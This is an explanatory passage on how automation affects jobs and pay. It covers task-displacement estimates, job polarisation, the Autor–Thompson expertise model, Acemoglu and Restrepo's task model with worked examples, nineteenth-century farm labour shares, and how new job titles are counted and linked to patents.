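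To test this, Autor and colleagues combined surveys of American workers from 1960 to 1998 with the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, a government guide to what each job involves. From the 1970s onwards, workers did less routine manual and mental work, and more analysis and communication. The shift was concentrated in the industries that computerised fastest. It was small in the 1960s, before computers were common, and sped up in each later decade. It also occurred at every level of education, so a better-educated workforce was not the main cause.

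These changes in tasks could explain 60 percent of the estimated growth in relative demand for graduates between 1970 and 1998. Almost half of that came from task changes within occupations that kept the same name. This estimate depends a good deal on method, since Autor and colleagues put it at 30 to 40 percent in an earlier draft.

### Job polarisation

Most routine work was in offices and factories, and it paid middling wages. Non-routine work was more common at the top and bottom of the pay scale. Managers, lawyers and doctors solve problems that nobody can reduce to rules. Cleaners, cooks and security guards need little formal training, but they have to see, move and respond to people in ways that computers could not copy. Computers also did not make these low-paid workers much more productive.

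Cheaper computers should shrink middle-paid occupations and raise the employment shares of high-paid and low-paid ones, a pattern economists call job polarisation. Maarten Goos and Alan Manning described it in Britain in their 2007 article "Lousy and Lovely Jobs". The prediction for pay at the bottom is less clear. Demand for cleaners and cooks may grow as other people become richer, but clerks and machine operators who lose their jobs may compete for the same work and hold its pay down.

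American employment has broadly followed the prediction, although low-paid work grew little until the 2000s. Mishel, Schmitt and Shierholz (2013), in *Assessing the Job Polarization Explanation of Growing Wage Inequality*, report that middle-paid occupations lost about 4.5 percentage points of total employment per decade between 1979 and 2007. High-paid occupations grew throughout, and fastest in the 1980s and 1990s. Service occupations, such as cleaning, food preparation and personal care, gained 0.3 points in the 1980s, 1.0 in the 1990s, and 3.0 per decade from 2000 to 2007. Changes in how statisticians classified occupations exaggerate some of the later growth.

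### Measuring how much work each group lost

In *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in US Wage Inequality*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2022) divided American workers into 500 groups by sex, education, age, race or ethnicity, and whether they were born in the United States. They then compared each group's real hourly pay in 1980 and 2016. Because the groups aren't based on occupation, a machine operator who loses a factory job and becomes a janitor stays in the same group, and the lower pay still counts in its average.

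For each group, they estimated task displacement, which is the share of its work that it lost directly to automation. For a single industry,

Task displacement = share of the group's pay earned in the industry × the group's relative specialisation in routine jobs there × percentage fall in the industry's labour share due to automation

A group's total is the sum over all industries. Relative specialisation compares the share of the group's pay in an industry that comes from routine jobs with the same share for all workers in that industry. The measure includes the fall in the labour share as an indicator of how many tasks workers have lost, because automation lowers that share.

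Suppose a group earned 40 percent of its pay in car factories and 60 percent in restaurants. In car factories, the group was 1.5 times as specialised in routine jobs as the average worker, and automation cut the labour share by 30 percent. This adds 0.4 × 1.5 × 30, or 18 percent, to the group's task displacement. In restaurants, the group was as specialised in routine jobs as the average worker, and automation cut the labour share by 5 percent, which adds 0.6 × 1 × 5, or 3 percent. The group's total task displacement is 21 percent.

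The last term in the formula is the hardest to measure because labour shares fall for many reasons. Acemoglu and Restrepo used data on 49 industries from 1987 to 2016 to estimate how well the adoption of robots, specialised software and dedicated machinery predicted the fall in each industry's labour share. These technologies accounted for 45 percent of the differences between industries in the size of that fall. Acemoglu and Restrepo's preferred measure counts only the part of the fall that the technologies predict. A simpler version, which attributes the whole fall to automation, gives very similar results for the 500 groups.

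Real pay fell by 12 percent among the fifth of workers with the most displacement and rose by about 26 percent among the least exposed groups. Displacement was about 25 percent for white men aged 26 to 35 who had not finished high school. That much displacement is associated in the estimates with a pay loss of roughly 40 log points relative to a group with none. Employment rates also fell about 4.4 points more in groups with 10 percentage points more displacement, mostly because people left the labour force.

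Displacement alone accounts for 67 percent of the variation in pay growth across the groups, or 53 to 55 percent after controlling for education, sex and the growth of different industries. The claim that automation explains 50 to 70 percent of changes in the American wage structure over four decades is based on these results. It applies to differences between the average pay of groups, not to the growth of inequality among people of the same age, sex, education and background, which was also large.

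Skill-biased technological change explains much less of the variation in pay growth once displacement is taken into account. When Acemoglu and Restrepo left displacement out, differences in pay growth by education accounted for 55 percent of the variation. When they included it, education accounted for less than 17 percent, and college graduates' pay no longer grew faster than that of high-school graduates. Much of the apparent rise in the reward for a degree may therefore reflect a growing pay penalty for having done routine work. Workers with postgraduate degrees are a partial exception, because displacement explains only 65 to 80 percent of their gain over high-school graduates.

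### Large effects on pay from small savings

Automation can change relative pay a great deal while adding little to productivity. Suppose a firm pays a worker $100 to do a task and then buys a machine that does it for $70. The economy saves $30, which lowers prices a little for everybody, but demand for the labour of the worker's group falls by the full $100. If the machine cost $99, the economy would save only $1 and the group would still lose $100 of demand.

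Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that between 1980 and 2016, machines took over tasks worth about 10 percent of national income and did them at about 30 percent lower cost. Multiplying the two figures gives an economy-wide productivity gain of about 3 percent, and their full calculation gives 3.4 percent. Productivity overall rose by 35 percent over the same period, so other kinds of progress must have produced nearly all the growth.

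In the model, a productivity gain of 3.4 percent raises average real pay by only 5.2 percent, too little to compensate the groups that lost the most work. In the calculation, automation lowered real pay for 131 of the 500 groups, a result the skill-bias model cannot produce. Those 131 groups made up 42 percent of the population in 1980. Men who had not finished high school lost 8.8 percent of their real pay.

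These figures include the effect of displaced workers competing for other work. White male high-school graduates aged 26 to 35 lost 5.5 percent of their pay, but would have lost 13.3 percent if they could not have moved into other tasks. Competition from them and other displaced workers lowered pay elsewhere. Hispanic women aged 36 to 45 who had not finished high school lost 3.3 percent, but would have gained 2.6 percent from automation without this competition. After allowing for this competition, automation explains about half of the changes in the wage structure and 80 percent of the rise in the college premium.

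The 30 percent saving comes from studies of industrial robots, and Acemoglu and Restrepo had no data on how savings differed across technologies. If software saved twice as much, the productivity gain would be larger and fewer groups would have lost out. But even a 60 percent saving on every task would imply a productivity gain of only about 6 percent.

### How reliable is the measure?

The measure rests on the assumptions that machines take over only routine tasks and that all groups in an industry lose their routine tasks at the same rate. Acemoglu and Restrepo got similar results without the first assumption, when they used the text of patents to identify the jobs open to automation. The second is harder to check and may well be wrong in places, for instance where seniority rules protect older workers.

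A more serious risk is mistaking the effects of other changes for those of automation. An industry's labour share also falls if its firms gain the power to charge higher prices, if unions weaken, or if imports undercut its workers. Controlling for these changes barely altered the estimates, and rising price mark-ups explained at most 3 percent of the variation in pay growth. Moving work abroad did have an effect, but explained only about 12 percent.

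Between 1950 and 1980, the pay of the groups that later lost the most work grew by roughly 50 percent, about as fast as everyone else's. If these groups had already been falling behind, automation would be a less convincing explanation for what happened to their pay after 1980.

The main tests do not control for the fall in the real minimum wage. One test partly makes up for this by allowing pay for workers in low-paid occupations to follow a different trend, and the result did not change. Acemoglu and Restrepo's regional comparisons give weaker support. Members of the same group fared worse in places with more displacement, but the effect was smaller than in the national data. They point out that migration and trade between regions would spread the losses, but a national change that harmed the same groups for another reason would produce the same pattern.

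Strong evidence shows that people who did routine work in automating industries fell behind in pay. Automation's exact contribution is less certain, because measuring it requires separating the effects of automation from those of everything else that happened in 49 industries.

### Employment and pay do not move together

If computers reduce demand for routine occupations, both employment and pay in those occupations should fall. Mishel and colleagues compared changes in occupations' shares of employment with growth in their pay, decade by decade, and found little or no connection. They concluded that job polarisation could not explain rising wage inequality.

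The timing also counts against the changing mix of occupations as an explanation for wage inequality. Middle-paid occupations have been shrinking since at least 1950, but wage inequality began to rise only at the end of the 1970s. In the lower half of the pay scale, it rose quickly and then stopped. The median woman earned 1.47 times as much as a woman at the 10th percentile in 1979 and 1.91 times as much in 1988, after which the gap stopped growing. The mix of occupations changed smoothly throughout, so it is an unlikely cause of such abrupt changes.

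Service occupations fit the theory especially badly. Between 1980 and 2005 their employment and pay both rose, as they should if demand was growing. But nearly all the growth in pay came in the late 1990s, when their share of employment was flat, and most of the growth in employment came in the 2000s, when their pay was falling.

Mishel and colleagues accept that technology changed which jobs people do, but they argue that schooling kept up with the demand for skill and that pay gaps grew for other reasons, including weaker unions, a lower real minimum wage, globalisation and high unemployment.

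These findings weaken theories about occupations more than they weaken Acemoglu and Restrepo's results about groups of workers. Suppose an office employs ten clerks, and the five lowest-paid lose their jobs and become cashiers for less pay. The average pay of clerks rises even though nobody has had a raise, while the average pay of the group that all ten belong to falls. Occupational averages can therefore hide a loss that shows up in the average pay of groups. However, this doesn't explain why pay rose in some routine occupations and fell in others.

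### Bookkeepers and stock clerks

Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, begin with two occupations in which computers took over many routine tasks. Accounting clerks used to record transactions and reconcile bank statements by hand. Stock clerks used to compile inventories and compute prices. Simple theories of automation imply that the two occupations should have fared alike, but the opposite happened:

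| | Employment, 1980 | Employment, 2018 | Real hourly pay, 1980 | Real hourly pay, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping and accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Between 1980 and 2018, the number of bookkeeping and accounting clerks fell by 31 percent while their pay rose by 39 percent. The number of stock clerks nearly tripled while their pay fell by 13 percent. Stock clerks earned more than bookkeeping and accounting clerks at the start of the period and about a third less at the end.

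Whether pay rose or fell depended on which tasks computers left to workers. An employer cannot easily hire a different person for each task in an occupation, so every worker must be able to do all the tasks that machines don't. The hardest of these determines who can take the job. After computers took over basic bookkeeping, accounting clerks spent more of their time finding the causes of discrepancies and making decisions, which requires training. Fewer people could do the job, and it paid more. Stock clerks were left with counting, weighing and shelving goods. Almost anyone could do that, so more people entered the occupation and pay fell.

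The same machine can raise one worker's pay and lower another's. If tasks are ranked from 1 to 10 by the expertise they require, a stock clerk's hardest task might rank 4 and an accounting clerk's 7. When machines can do everything up to 3, both clerks' pay rises because they can concentrate on harder work. When machines reach 4, the stock clerk's expertise becomes worthless and their pay drops, while the accounting clerk still has the tasks ranked 5 to 7. The accounting clerk's pay keeps rising until machines reach 7, and then it drops too.

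In Autor and Thompson's formal model, every occupation has generic tasks as well as expert ones. Generic tasks, such as greeting customers, need no expertise, and machines cannot do them. An occupation's pay rises as automation approaches its most expert task, then falls suddenly to the level that any worker can earn. Pay then begins to rise again as machines make the whole economy more productive. Automation always increases total output but never makes everybody better off.

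Part of the bookkeepers' gain was general wage growth. Between 1980 and 2018, average real pay rose by roughly 23 log points across all occupations and by 33 for bookkeeping and accounting clerks. The clerks gained only about 10 log points on the average worker, while stock clerks fell behind by about 37. Because the figures compare different people in 1980 and 2018, they don't show what happened to the bookkeepers who left or whether those who stayed got raises. Autor and Thompson tried to separate changes in a given worker's pay from changes in who does the job, but their estimates were too imprecise to do so.

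### Measuring expertise by words

Testing the theory on many occupations requires a measure of how much expertise each task takes. Autor and Thompson based theirs on the words in official job descriptions. Specialists use rare words when common ones would take too long, so a description that contains such words probably refers to specialised work. A rare word is a stronger sign of expertise if it appears mostly in one field, as "elasticity" does in economics, than if it appears in writing on all kinds of subjects, as "pernicious" does.

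Autor and Thompson took a score for each word from a guide based on 60,000 samples of school and college reading. The score combines how often a word appears with how widely it is spread across subjects. "Luminance", for example, is about a thousand times less common than "color". They averaged the scores of the words in each task, then averaged the task scores for each occupation, and adjusted for words such as "mop" that are rare in print but familiar to any child.

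The measure predicts pay fairly well. In 2018 it accounted for 49 percent of the variation in average pay across 303 occupations, up from 32 percent in 1980. It also predicted pay among occupations with similarly educated workers, so it captures more than years of schooling. But it gets some occupations wrong. Dental assistants, for example, score well above computer scientists but earn less than half as much. Managers' scores are unreliable because their job descriptions contain vague phrases such as "prepare plans".

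Autor and Thompson compared occupation descriptions from 1977 and 2018 to see how the work had changed. Because the wording differs even where the work is the same, they used a language model to match tasks by meaning. File clerks, for instance, no longer operate keypunch machines and now enter data into computer systems. To measure the change in the expertise each occupation requires, Autor and Thompson compared the expertise of the lost and added tasks with that of the tasks that remained. This measure only approximates the theory, because it uses the average expertise across tasks and the theory is about an occupation's hardest task.

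### What happened in 303 occupations

In occupations that came to require more expertise, pay rose and employment fell relative to other occupations. An increase of one standard deviation in required expertise predicts about 18 log points higher pay, and an increase of a tenth of a standard deviation predicts about 5 log points lower employment. Both estimates control for changes in the number of tasks and for trends in 12 broad groups of occupations.

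Occupations that gained tasks tended to employ more people and pay more. A 10 percent increase in tasks predicts about 3 log points more pay and 14 log points more employment. Extra tasks raise demand for the workers who do them, whereas requiring more expertise reduces the number of people who qualify.

This could explain why Mishel and colleagues found so little connection between employment and pay. Changes in the number of tasks move the two in the same direction, while changes in expertise move them in opposite directions. When both changes occur at once, the overall correlation can be close to zero even if technology causes both. Researchers can test this explanation, even though it allows pay and employment to move together or apart, because a separate measure of expertise lets them predict in advance which should happen.

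The effects are also modest. Changes in expertise explain only about 4 percent of the variation in occupations' pay growth that remains after accounting for the other factors in the equation. The evidence on employment comes mainly from tasks that occupations lost, because the estimates for added tasks are too imprecise to be informative.

These correlations don't show that automation caused the changes. For a stronger test, Autor and Thompson calculated how the expertise required in each occupation would change if all the routine tasks it had in 1977 disappeared. Of the 300 occupations that had some non-routine tasks, they predicted that 127 would require less expertise and 173 would require more. Relative pay fell in the first group and rose in the second. Because the prediction uses only information from 1977, later changes in pay cannot have influenced it. But occupations with difficult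 non-routine work may also have gained from the general growth in demand for graduates, so the test does not fully isolate the effect of automation.

### Why there are fewer bookkeepers

The same test gives much weaker support to the claim about employment. Across all 300 occupations, the predicted gain in expertise was almost unrelated to employment growth. A strong negative relationship appeared only after Autor and Thompson removed four occupations: telephone operators, office machine operators, textile machine operators, and operators of lathes and milling machines.

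They removed these four occupations because employment in them had collapsed, probably from both automation and foreign trade. Their model assumes that machines always leave some tasks for people in every occupation, which was barely true of these four. But occupations that machines have nearly eliminated are among the clearest examples of what automation can do, and without them the result applies only to occupations that survive automation in reasonable numbers. The effects on pay were similar with and without the four.

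In Autor and Thompson's account of why employment fell where required expertise rose, employers would hire more accounting clerks if more people were qualified. They acknowledge that clerks may instead have become so productive that fewer of them could do all the work customers wanted. Suppose software lets each clerk handle twice as many accounts, and the lower price leads firms to buy only 30 percent more bookkeeping. Firms then need 35 percent fewer clerks, however many people are qualified. Autor and Thompson rule this out in their model by assuming that customers respond strongly to lower prices, so that higher productivity always increases an occupation's share of total output.

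The rise in bookkeepers' pay favours the first explanation, because weaker demand for bookkeepers would normally lower their pay. But pay could also have risen if employers kept their most skilled bookkeepers and dismissed the rest. If too few people are qualified, training workers who hope to move up would create more of these better-paid jobs, though at somewhat lower pay. But if customers already have as much bookkeeping as they want, newly trained bookkeepers would mostly compete with existing ones for the same work.

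## How new tasks offset the work that machines take over

Bookkeepers' pay rose because computers left them with the tasks that required expertise. But if machines only took tasks away, the labour share would keep falling as people had fewer left to do. Instead, it held roughly steady for much of the twentieth century, even as tractors, automatic telephone exchanges and early computers arrived. Acemoglu and Restrepo explain this with a model in which new tasks for people appear while machines take over old ones.

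### Tasks on a line

The model places all tasks on a line, from the oldest on the left to the newest on the right. The line runs from N − 1 to N, so it is always one unit long. Machines can do every task up to a point I, and only people can do the tasks beyond it. In the clothing industry, for example, spinning and weaving are to the left of I, and market research and brand management might be to the right. People's advantage over machines grows from left to right.

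Automation moves I to the right, so machines can do more of the tasks on the line. New tasks raise N, which adds work for people at the right-hand end. The line's length is fixed, so the oldest tasks, which machines do, drop off the left-hand end.

Let L be the hours people work and K the quantity of machines. A is how productive people are across all their tasks, and B is the same for machines. Output is then

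Y = P × [G^(1/σ) × (AL)^((σ − 1)/σ) + (1 − G)^(1/σ) × (BK)^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

G is the share of tasks that people do, adjusted for how good people and machines are at each task. It falls when I rises and grows when N rises. P measures the productivity gained by giving each task to people or machines, whichever do it more cheaply. The elasticity σ measures how easily firms can substitute one task for another.

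If W is the wage and R the cost of renting a machine, the labour share is

Labour share = 1 ÷ [1 + ((1 − G)/G) × ((R/B) ÷ (W/A))^(1 − σ)]

The labour share therefore depends on who does which tasks, through G, and on the cost of machine work relative to human work. When σ is 1, relative cost drops out and the formula becomes

Labour share = N − I

Relative cost has little effect on the labour share, even when σ is 0.8, the value Acemoglu and Restrepo use. Suppose G is 0.60 and human and machine work cost the same, so that the labour share is 60 percent. If human work becomes 10 percent more expensive relative to machine work, the share rises only to about 60.5 percent. If G falls to 0.55 instead, the share drops to 55 percent. In a model without tasks, technology can change only A and B, so large movements in the labour share are hard to produce.

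### A worked example

In the simple case, σ equals 1 and the number of workers and machines is fixed. N starts at 1 and I at 0.40, so people do 60 percent of the tasks and receive 60 percent of output. Machines then take over another 5 percent of tasks, at a 30 percent lower cost than human labour. Later, new tasks raise N by 0.05.

| | N | I | Labour share | Output | Wage bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
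| Start | 1.00 | 0.40 | 60% | 100 | 60.0 |
| After automation | 1.00 | 0.45 | 55% | 101.8 | 56.0 |
| After new tasks | 1.05 | 0.45 | 60% | at least 101.8 | at least 61.1 |

Automation cuts the labour share to 55 percent, so output would have to rise by 9.1 percent to keep the wage bill at 60. Output rises by only 1.8 percent, so the wage bill falls by 6.7 percent. In log points, the displacement effect lowers the wage bill by 8.7 and the productivity effect raises it by 1.8, for a net fall of 6.9.

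Output rises by 1.8 percent, slightly more than the 1.5 percent found by multiplying 5 percent of tasks by a 30 percent saving, because firms use more of a task when it becomes cheaper. Even so, 1.8 percent is a high estimate. With a fixed number of machines, spreading them over more tasks makes machine time more expensive, so the saving shrinks as automation proceeds. If the saving is 30 percent only on the first of these tasks, and machines are equally suited to all of them, output rises by about 1.3 percent and the wage bill falls by 7.2 percent.

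The new tasks restore the 60 percent share. This reinstatement effect adds 8.7 log points to the wage bill, exactly offsetting the displacement effect. The wage bill ends up at least 1.8 percent higher than at the start. New tasks also raise output, because they replace the oldest tasks, and having people do the new tasks costs less than having machines do the old ones. In the model, new tasks always increase the demand for labour, while automation may increase or reduce it.

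The offset is exact only if new tasks replace old ones. Acemoglu and Restrepo also describe a version in which firms add new tasks and keep all the old ones, and the effects have the same direction. But in the simple case the labour share is then (N − I)/N, so raising N to 1.05 restores it only to about 57 percent. Restoring it to 60 percent would require raising N to 1.125, or two and a half times as many new tasks.

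### Automation that barely saves money

Automation takes the same bite out of the labour share whether a machine is slightly cheaper than a worker or vastly cheaper. Only the gain in output differs. The table shows what happens to output and the wage bill when machines take over the same 5 percent of tasks at different savings:

| Saving on each automated task | Change in output | Change in wage bill |
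|---|---|---|
| 10% | +0.5% | −7.8% |
| 30% | +1.8% | −6.7% |
| 50% | +3.5% | −5.1% |
| 80% | +8.4% | −0.7% |
| 90% | +12.2% | +2.9% |

In this example, the wage bill would fall unless machines could do the tasks for less than about 18 percent of what people cost. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore argue that the main threat to employment and pay comes from "so-so technologies", which replace people but barely raise productivity, rather than from brilliant ones. Their example is automated customer service, which replaced human representatives but many people consider poor. If it had been much better and cheaper, it would have replaced just as many representatives but left customers with more money to spend on other things.

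The saving also depends on the wage. A machine that does $100 worth of human work for $70 saves 30 percent, but if pay were a fifth lower, the same work would cost $80 and the machine would save only 12.5 percent. Automation would then cut the wage bill by 7.7 percent, one percentage point more than before. So automation is more likely to raise the demand for labour where workers are scarce and well paid.

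Acemoglu and Restrepo suggest that this is why automation appears to have had better effects in Germany, Japan and South Korea, whose workforces are ageing quickly, than in the United States. They also use it to reinterpret the historian John Habakkuk's argument that scarce labour helped the American economy grow faster than Britain's in the nineteenth century. High wages encouraged firms to automate and made each act of automation more productive, which raised wages further.

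Making machines better at the tasks they already do can be good for workers even when giving machines new tasks is not. A better tractor usually replaces an older tractor, not a farmhand, and the cheaper harvest increases demand for the work that people still do. With a labour share of 60 percent and an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.8, making machines 10 log points more productive at their existing tasks raises the wage bill by about 5 log points.

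### When firms can buy more machines

The worked example keeps the number of machines fixed, which is reasonable for a short period but not for decades. In the example, automation raises machine owners' share of output from 40 to 45 percent and the rental price of each machine by about 15 percent. The higher rental price attracts investment in more machines, which make people more productive in the tasks that only people can do.

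*The Race between Man and Machine* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2018) extends the model to include this investment. Suppose investors keep adding machines until the rental price falls back to its original level. In the worked example, there are then about 28 percent more machines, and output is about 14 percent higher than at the start. The wage, which had fallen 6.7 percent, is now about 4 percent above its starting level, even without new tasks. The labour share is still 55 percent, though, so pay has risen much less than output.

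In this long run, any automation that saves money raises the wage, but so-so automation raises it very little. For example, if machines are equally suited to all the newly automated tasks and save only 1 percent at the starting prices, wages end up less than 0.1 percent higher.

This result applies to the average wage, because the model has only one kind of worker. When workers differ, those who used to do the automated tasks can be permanently worse off, like the 131 groups of American workers whose pay fell in Acemoglu and Restrepo's calculation.

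In the extended model, automation can also slow further automation. It lowers the cost of producing with labour, which gives inventors less reason to automate and more reason to create new tasks. The two kinds of innovation can then advance at the same rate indefinitely, keeping the labour share constant. But if machines are cheap enough relative to labour in the long run, firms eventually automate everything.

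### American farms after 1850

American farming is Acemoglu and Restrepo's main historical example. From the middle of the nineteenth century, horse-drawn reapers and harvesters replaced much manual labour. They take their figures from Budd's *Factor Shares, 1850-1910* (1960). Hired workers' share of farm income fell from 33 percent in 1850 to 17 percent in 1910, after adjusting for the changing proportion of hired workers on farms. In the rest of the private economy, which Budd calls industry, hired workers' share of income rose from 47 to 55 percent.

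Acemoglu and Restrepo interpret the fall in farming as displacement, and the rise in industry as a result of new jobs for people, including work in farm-equipment factories and cotton mills and, later, clerical work. They also point to the composition effect, which is the change in labour demand when production moves between industries with different labour shares. Farming shrank from 36 to 20 percent of private income. By Budd's unadjusted figures, hired workers' share of all private income rose from 41.5 to 47.0 percent over the period, but it would have fallen to 40.6 percent if farming had kept its original weight.

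However, most people who worked on farms were not hired. They were farmers and their families, and their earnings do not count as wages. Budd also estimated labour's share with these people included, by assuming that each earned as much as a hired worker in the same sector:

| | Farming, hired workers only | Farming, with self-employed and family workers | Industry, hired workers only | Industry, with self-employed workers |
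|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1850 | 31.5% | 93.3% | 47.1% | 54.5% |
| 1870 | 25.8% | 70.2% | 48.9% | 59.5% |
| 1890 | 20.0% | 77.6% | 56.6% | 67.1% |
| 1910 | 14.6% | 60.5% | 54.9% | 62.8% |

Labour's share in farming still falls a long way on this broader measure, which supports the claim of displacement. But on the same measure, farming has a higher labour share than industry for most of the period, so the move out of farming reduced labour's share of private income instead of raising it. The overall share fell from 68 to 62 percent, and Budd attributes close to half of that fall to the decline of farming. Farm families probably worked fewer paid hours than hired hands, so the 93 percent figure for 1850 is likely too high. Even so, the composition effect in this example depends on whether farm families' work counts as labour.

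Slavery also complicates the measured decline in labor's share of farm income. Budd included the crops that enslaved people grew in farm income but counted no wages for them. About a million enslaved people worked on farms in 1850, roughly a fifth of the farm workforce. After emancipation, the number of hired farm workers rose from 1.5 million in 1860 to 2.5 million in 1870, while their total share of farm income barely changed. Budd's adjustment turns this nearly flat share into a drop from 30 to 19 percent, about two thirds of the decline that Acemoglu and Restrepo cite. The end of slavery changed who counted as a hired worker in the same decade that reapers were spreading, and the two effects cannot be separated using these figures.

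The evidence for new tasks in industry is weaker still. Part of the rise in industry's wage share came from employees replacing self-employed proprietors, which need not involve any new tasks. When Budd used separate data on output and earnings to check labour's share after 1870, he concluded that any increase in industry must have been modest or nonexistent. He also warned that the estimates for 1850 and 1860 were especially rough.

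It is much clearer that mechanisation did not reduce the total demand for labour. Private income grew about twelvefold in current dollars between 1850 and 1910, while the number of private-sector workers grew less than fivefold. Even the farm workforce more than doubled, from 4.9 to 11.6 million, as population and farmland grew. The non-farm workforce rose from 2.6 to 24.1 million. Most of the new industrial jobs therefore went to a growing population rather than to people reapers had put out of work.

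The large drop in the number of farm workers came later. According to official figures cited by Quartz (2026), the number of self-employed and family farm workers fell from 7.6 million in 1950 to 2.06 million in 2000.

### What the model assumes about new tasks

Acemoglu and Restrepo assume that people have the advantage in new tasks. They acknowledge that technology also creates tasks that suit machines better, such as automated detection, but they use "new tasks" only for those that suit people. The claim that new tasks always raise the labour share therefore follows largely from the definition. In the worked example, if machines did the new tasks from the start, the labour share would stay at 55 percent however many tasks appeared. A new product or industry raises the labour share only if enough of the work it creates goes to people.

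The model also assumes that firms adopt every new task immediately. This is profitable only if people can do the newest task more cheaply than machines can do the oldest one, which requires that wages not be too high relative to the cost of machines. Automation requires wages high enough to make machines the cheaper choice in every task they can do. If either condition fails, a technology can exist without changing who does the work. Even when both hold, firms may be unable to find workers with the right skills. Acemoglu and Restrepo mention this mismatch as a possible obstacle to new tasks, but the basic model does not include training, job search or delays.

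The model also does not guarantee that new tasks will arrive at the same rate as automation. The basic version takes N and I as given, so they could rise together for a century and then diverge. Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimates for the United States suggest that reinstatement has fallen behind displacement since the late 1980s.

Restrepo (2024), in *Automation*, reviews the research and finds wide qualitative support for the task model and for the displacement effect. This is good reason to accept that machines reduce demand for the people whose tasks they take over. But evidence of displacement doesn't show how many new tasks appear or who does them.

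The most important gap in the basic model is that it cannot explain why a new job should pay more than an existing one. All workers in the model are alike, so they earn the same wage whether they do the newest task or the oldest one still left to people. New tasks can make jobs better paid in general by increasing the demand for labour, but the formulas also don't determine how a larger wage bill is divided between more jobs and higher pay. Most of the increase will go into extra jobs if many people are willing to start work at the going wage, and into higher pay if few are.

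When Acemoglu and Restrepo extend the 2018 model to workers with different skills, inequality rises while the economy adjusts to either faster automation or a wave of new tasks. More skilled workers have the advantage in new tasks at first, and less skilled workers benefit later, as the tasks become standard. Only data on the people who do new work can show whether it pays more, and for how long.

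## How new work is counted, what it pays and why its advantage fades

Most of what economists know about new work comes from an index of about 35,000 job titles kept by the US Census Bureau. Census forms ask people to describe their job in their own words, and clerks use the index to assign each answer to one of several hundred broader occupations. When clerks keep finding a title that fits nothing in the index, managers decide whether it is distinct and common enough to add.

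The economist Jeffrey Lin showed in a 2011 article, "Technological Adaptation, Cities, and New Work", how to measure new work from additions to official lists like this one. A researcher compares one edition with the next and marks the titles that appear for the first time. The Bureau doesn't publish the number of people who hold each title, so Lin estimated it:

Employment in new titles = employment in the occupation × new titles as a share of all its titles

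If an occupation employs 100,000 people and 10 of its 200 titles are new, the estimate is 5,000 people in new work.

A kind of work enters the index when it becomes common, not when somebody first does it. Orville and Wilbur Wright each gave their occupation as "Merchant, bicycle" in the 1900 census and "Inventor, aeroplane" in the 1910 census, but "airplane designer" entered the index only in 1950. "Sommelier" entered in 2010. Many additions, such as "tattooer" in 1950 and "conference planner" in 1990, reflect changing tastes and rising incomes more than technology.

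### Where new titles appeared

Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024), in *New Frontiers*, applied Lin's method to the period from 1940 to 2018. They excluded additions that only reworded an old title, such as "software applications developer" when "software developer" was already in the index. They estimated that about 60 percent of Americans employed in 2018 worked in job titles added since 1940. The share was 74 percent among professionals and 46 percent among production workers.

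From 1940 to 1980, new job titles appeared in roughly the same occupations where people already worked, including many middle-paid ones in factories and offices. After 1980, far fewer appeared in construction, transport, production and clerical work. New professional jobs made up for all of this decline among college-educated workers, while new jobs in low-paid personal and health services made up for most of it among workers without a college education. Job polarisation therefore came partly from a change in where new work appeared, as well as from machines taking over existing middle-paid work.

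### Inventions that add work and inventions that replace it

Autor and colleagues compared the text of American patents issued between 1920 and 2018 with descriptions of occupations to find out where new work comes from. They distinguished augmenting inventions, which improve or extend what an occupation produces, from automating inventions, which do tasks that workers in the occupation used to do.

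The researchers used job titles to describe what each occupation produces, and counted patents that matched them as augmenting. A 1999 patent for strengthening and repairing fingernails, for example, matched the occupation that includes fingernail technicians. The researchers used the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles* to describe the tasks workers do, and counted patents that matched those tasks as automating. A 1976 patent for an automatic mail-processing machine, for example, matched the tasks of mail handlers. In each decade, they kept the 15 percent of matches with the most similar texts, and gave more weight to patents that later patents cited often. One patent could count as augmenting for one occupation and automating for another.

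Occupations with many augmenting patents also tended to have many automating ones, with a correlation of 0.63 before 1980 and 0.74 afterwards. But some occupations had much more of one kind. Between 1940 and 1980, elevator operators and typesetters were more exposed to automation than to augmentation. After 1980, the same was true of machinists and cabinetmakers, while industrial engineers were more exposed to augmentation.

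Comparing detailed occupations within the same broad group, Autor and colleagues found that those with 10 percent more augmenting patents gained about 2 percent more new job titles over a decade. After they controlled for augmenting patents, automating patents did not clearly predict new titles.

This method risks circularity because the same index supplies both the titles used to match patents to occupations and the new titles to be explained. Once "solar photovoltaic electrician" is in the index, for instance, solar patents will match that occupation more easily. Autor and colleagues therefore removed each decade's new titles before matching the patents, and got similar results.

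### Testing for cause and effect

The link could still run the other way. If customers want more of what an occupation produces, employers may create new specialities in it and inventors may turn their attention to it, without either causing the other. Autor and colleagues tried to rule this out by using breakthroughs from two decades earlier:

1. They identified breakthrough patents, whose text had little in common with earlier patents but a lot in common with later ones, and kept the top tenth in each decade.
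2. They checked that breakthroughs in a field led to more patents in that field 20 years later, and that patenting had not already been unusually high before the breakthroughs.
3. They worked out which occupations were most exposed to these early breakthroughs, and used only the resulting differences in later patents to explain new titles and employment.

The estimates barely changed. A 10 percent increase in augmenting patents still produced about 2 percent more new titles, and automating patents had no clear effect. Augmenting inventions also increased employment in an occupation, while automating inventions reduced it. This is much better evidence than the simple correlation, but it depends on the assumption that a breakthrough affects jobs 20 years later only through the inventions that follow it. The estimates for 1940 to 1980 are also less reliable, because breakthroughs predicted later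 patents less well in that period.

Demand affects how many new job titles appear, even without a new invention. Occupations more exposed to competition from Chinese imports gained fewer new titles after 1990, though they had not lagged in the previous two decades. Occupations gained more new titles when shifts in the population's age structure raised demand for what they produce. This helps explain why so many new titles appeared in personal services, where few inventions augment the work.

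### A weaker boost from invention

The link between augmenting inventions and new job titles has weakened. A 10 percent increase in augmenting patents was associated with about 2.6 percent more new titles per decade between 1940 and 1980, but only about 1.4 percent more between 1980 and 2018.

Autor and colleagues found a similar change in labour demand, which they measured by each occupation's employment and wage bill. The negative effect of automating inventions has grown over the past four decades, while the positive effect of augmenting ones has not. If that is right, the same mix of inventions is now worse for labour demand than it used to be.

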